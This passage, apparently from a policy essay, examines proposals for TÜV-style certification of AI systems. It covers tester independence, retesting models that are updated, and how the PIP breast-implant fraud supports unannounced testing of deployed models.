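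None of this makes the argument for testing wrong. Developers have at least as strong a financial interest in assessing themselves, and the association openly registers what it wants. The September proposal gives it a better reply, because it would let public authorities do the tests. If private organisations tested on the state's behalf, and the state chose and paid them, a developer could not choose a lenient tester. The joint certificate lacks this protection because the company seeking certification is the customer.

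Experience with testing boilers and cars also may not help much with AI, since developers keep changing their models. In September 2026 *Wie gut KI ist*, an article in the regional newspaper Schwarzwälder Bote, asked whether there would ever be a TÜV sticker for ChatGPT and called certification difficult. The white paper recommends continuing to test models in operation. This is right in principle, but someone has to decide which updates are large enough to need a new test, and frequent tests could be too expensive for small companies.

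The reply about expertise is convincing for some uses. As Juergens puts it, the TÜV organisations have always been good at assuming the worst. If a model controls a valve in a chemical plant, a plant inspector can't predict when the model will make a mistake, but knows what happens if the valve opens at the wrong moment and can insist on a mechanical lock that prevents it. Such knowledge is scarce among people who test only models. It helps much less with a model that might assist in cyberattacks, where there is no plant to inspect or lock to fit. The certificate's pilot does not settle the matter either, because its partners were a software company, a police force and a care service, and testing a frontier model would be a different job.

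The worst precedent involves TÜV Rheinland, one of the lab's owners. It had certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a case that began with a German patient's claim for damages, the Court of Justice of the European Union recorded that TÜV Rheinland had made eight visits to the factory over about ten years, all announced, and had never inspected the business records or ordered a test of the implants. The court held that the law at the time imposed no general duty to make unannounced visits, inspect records or test devices, but that a notified body had to act if there was evidence of a fault. A Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

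PIP deceived its inspectors, and no system of checks catches every fraud, but the EU has still tightened its rules for medical devices. Notified bodies must now visit implant manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their products. An AI certificate based on documents and arranged visits would be open to the same kind of deception as the old system. To do the equivalent of taking an implant off the production line, an assessor would test the version of the AI system that customers are using, without telling the provider beforehand.
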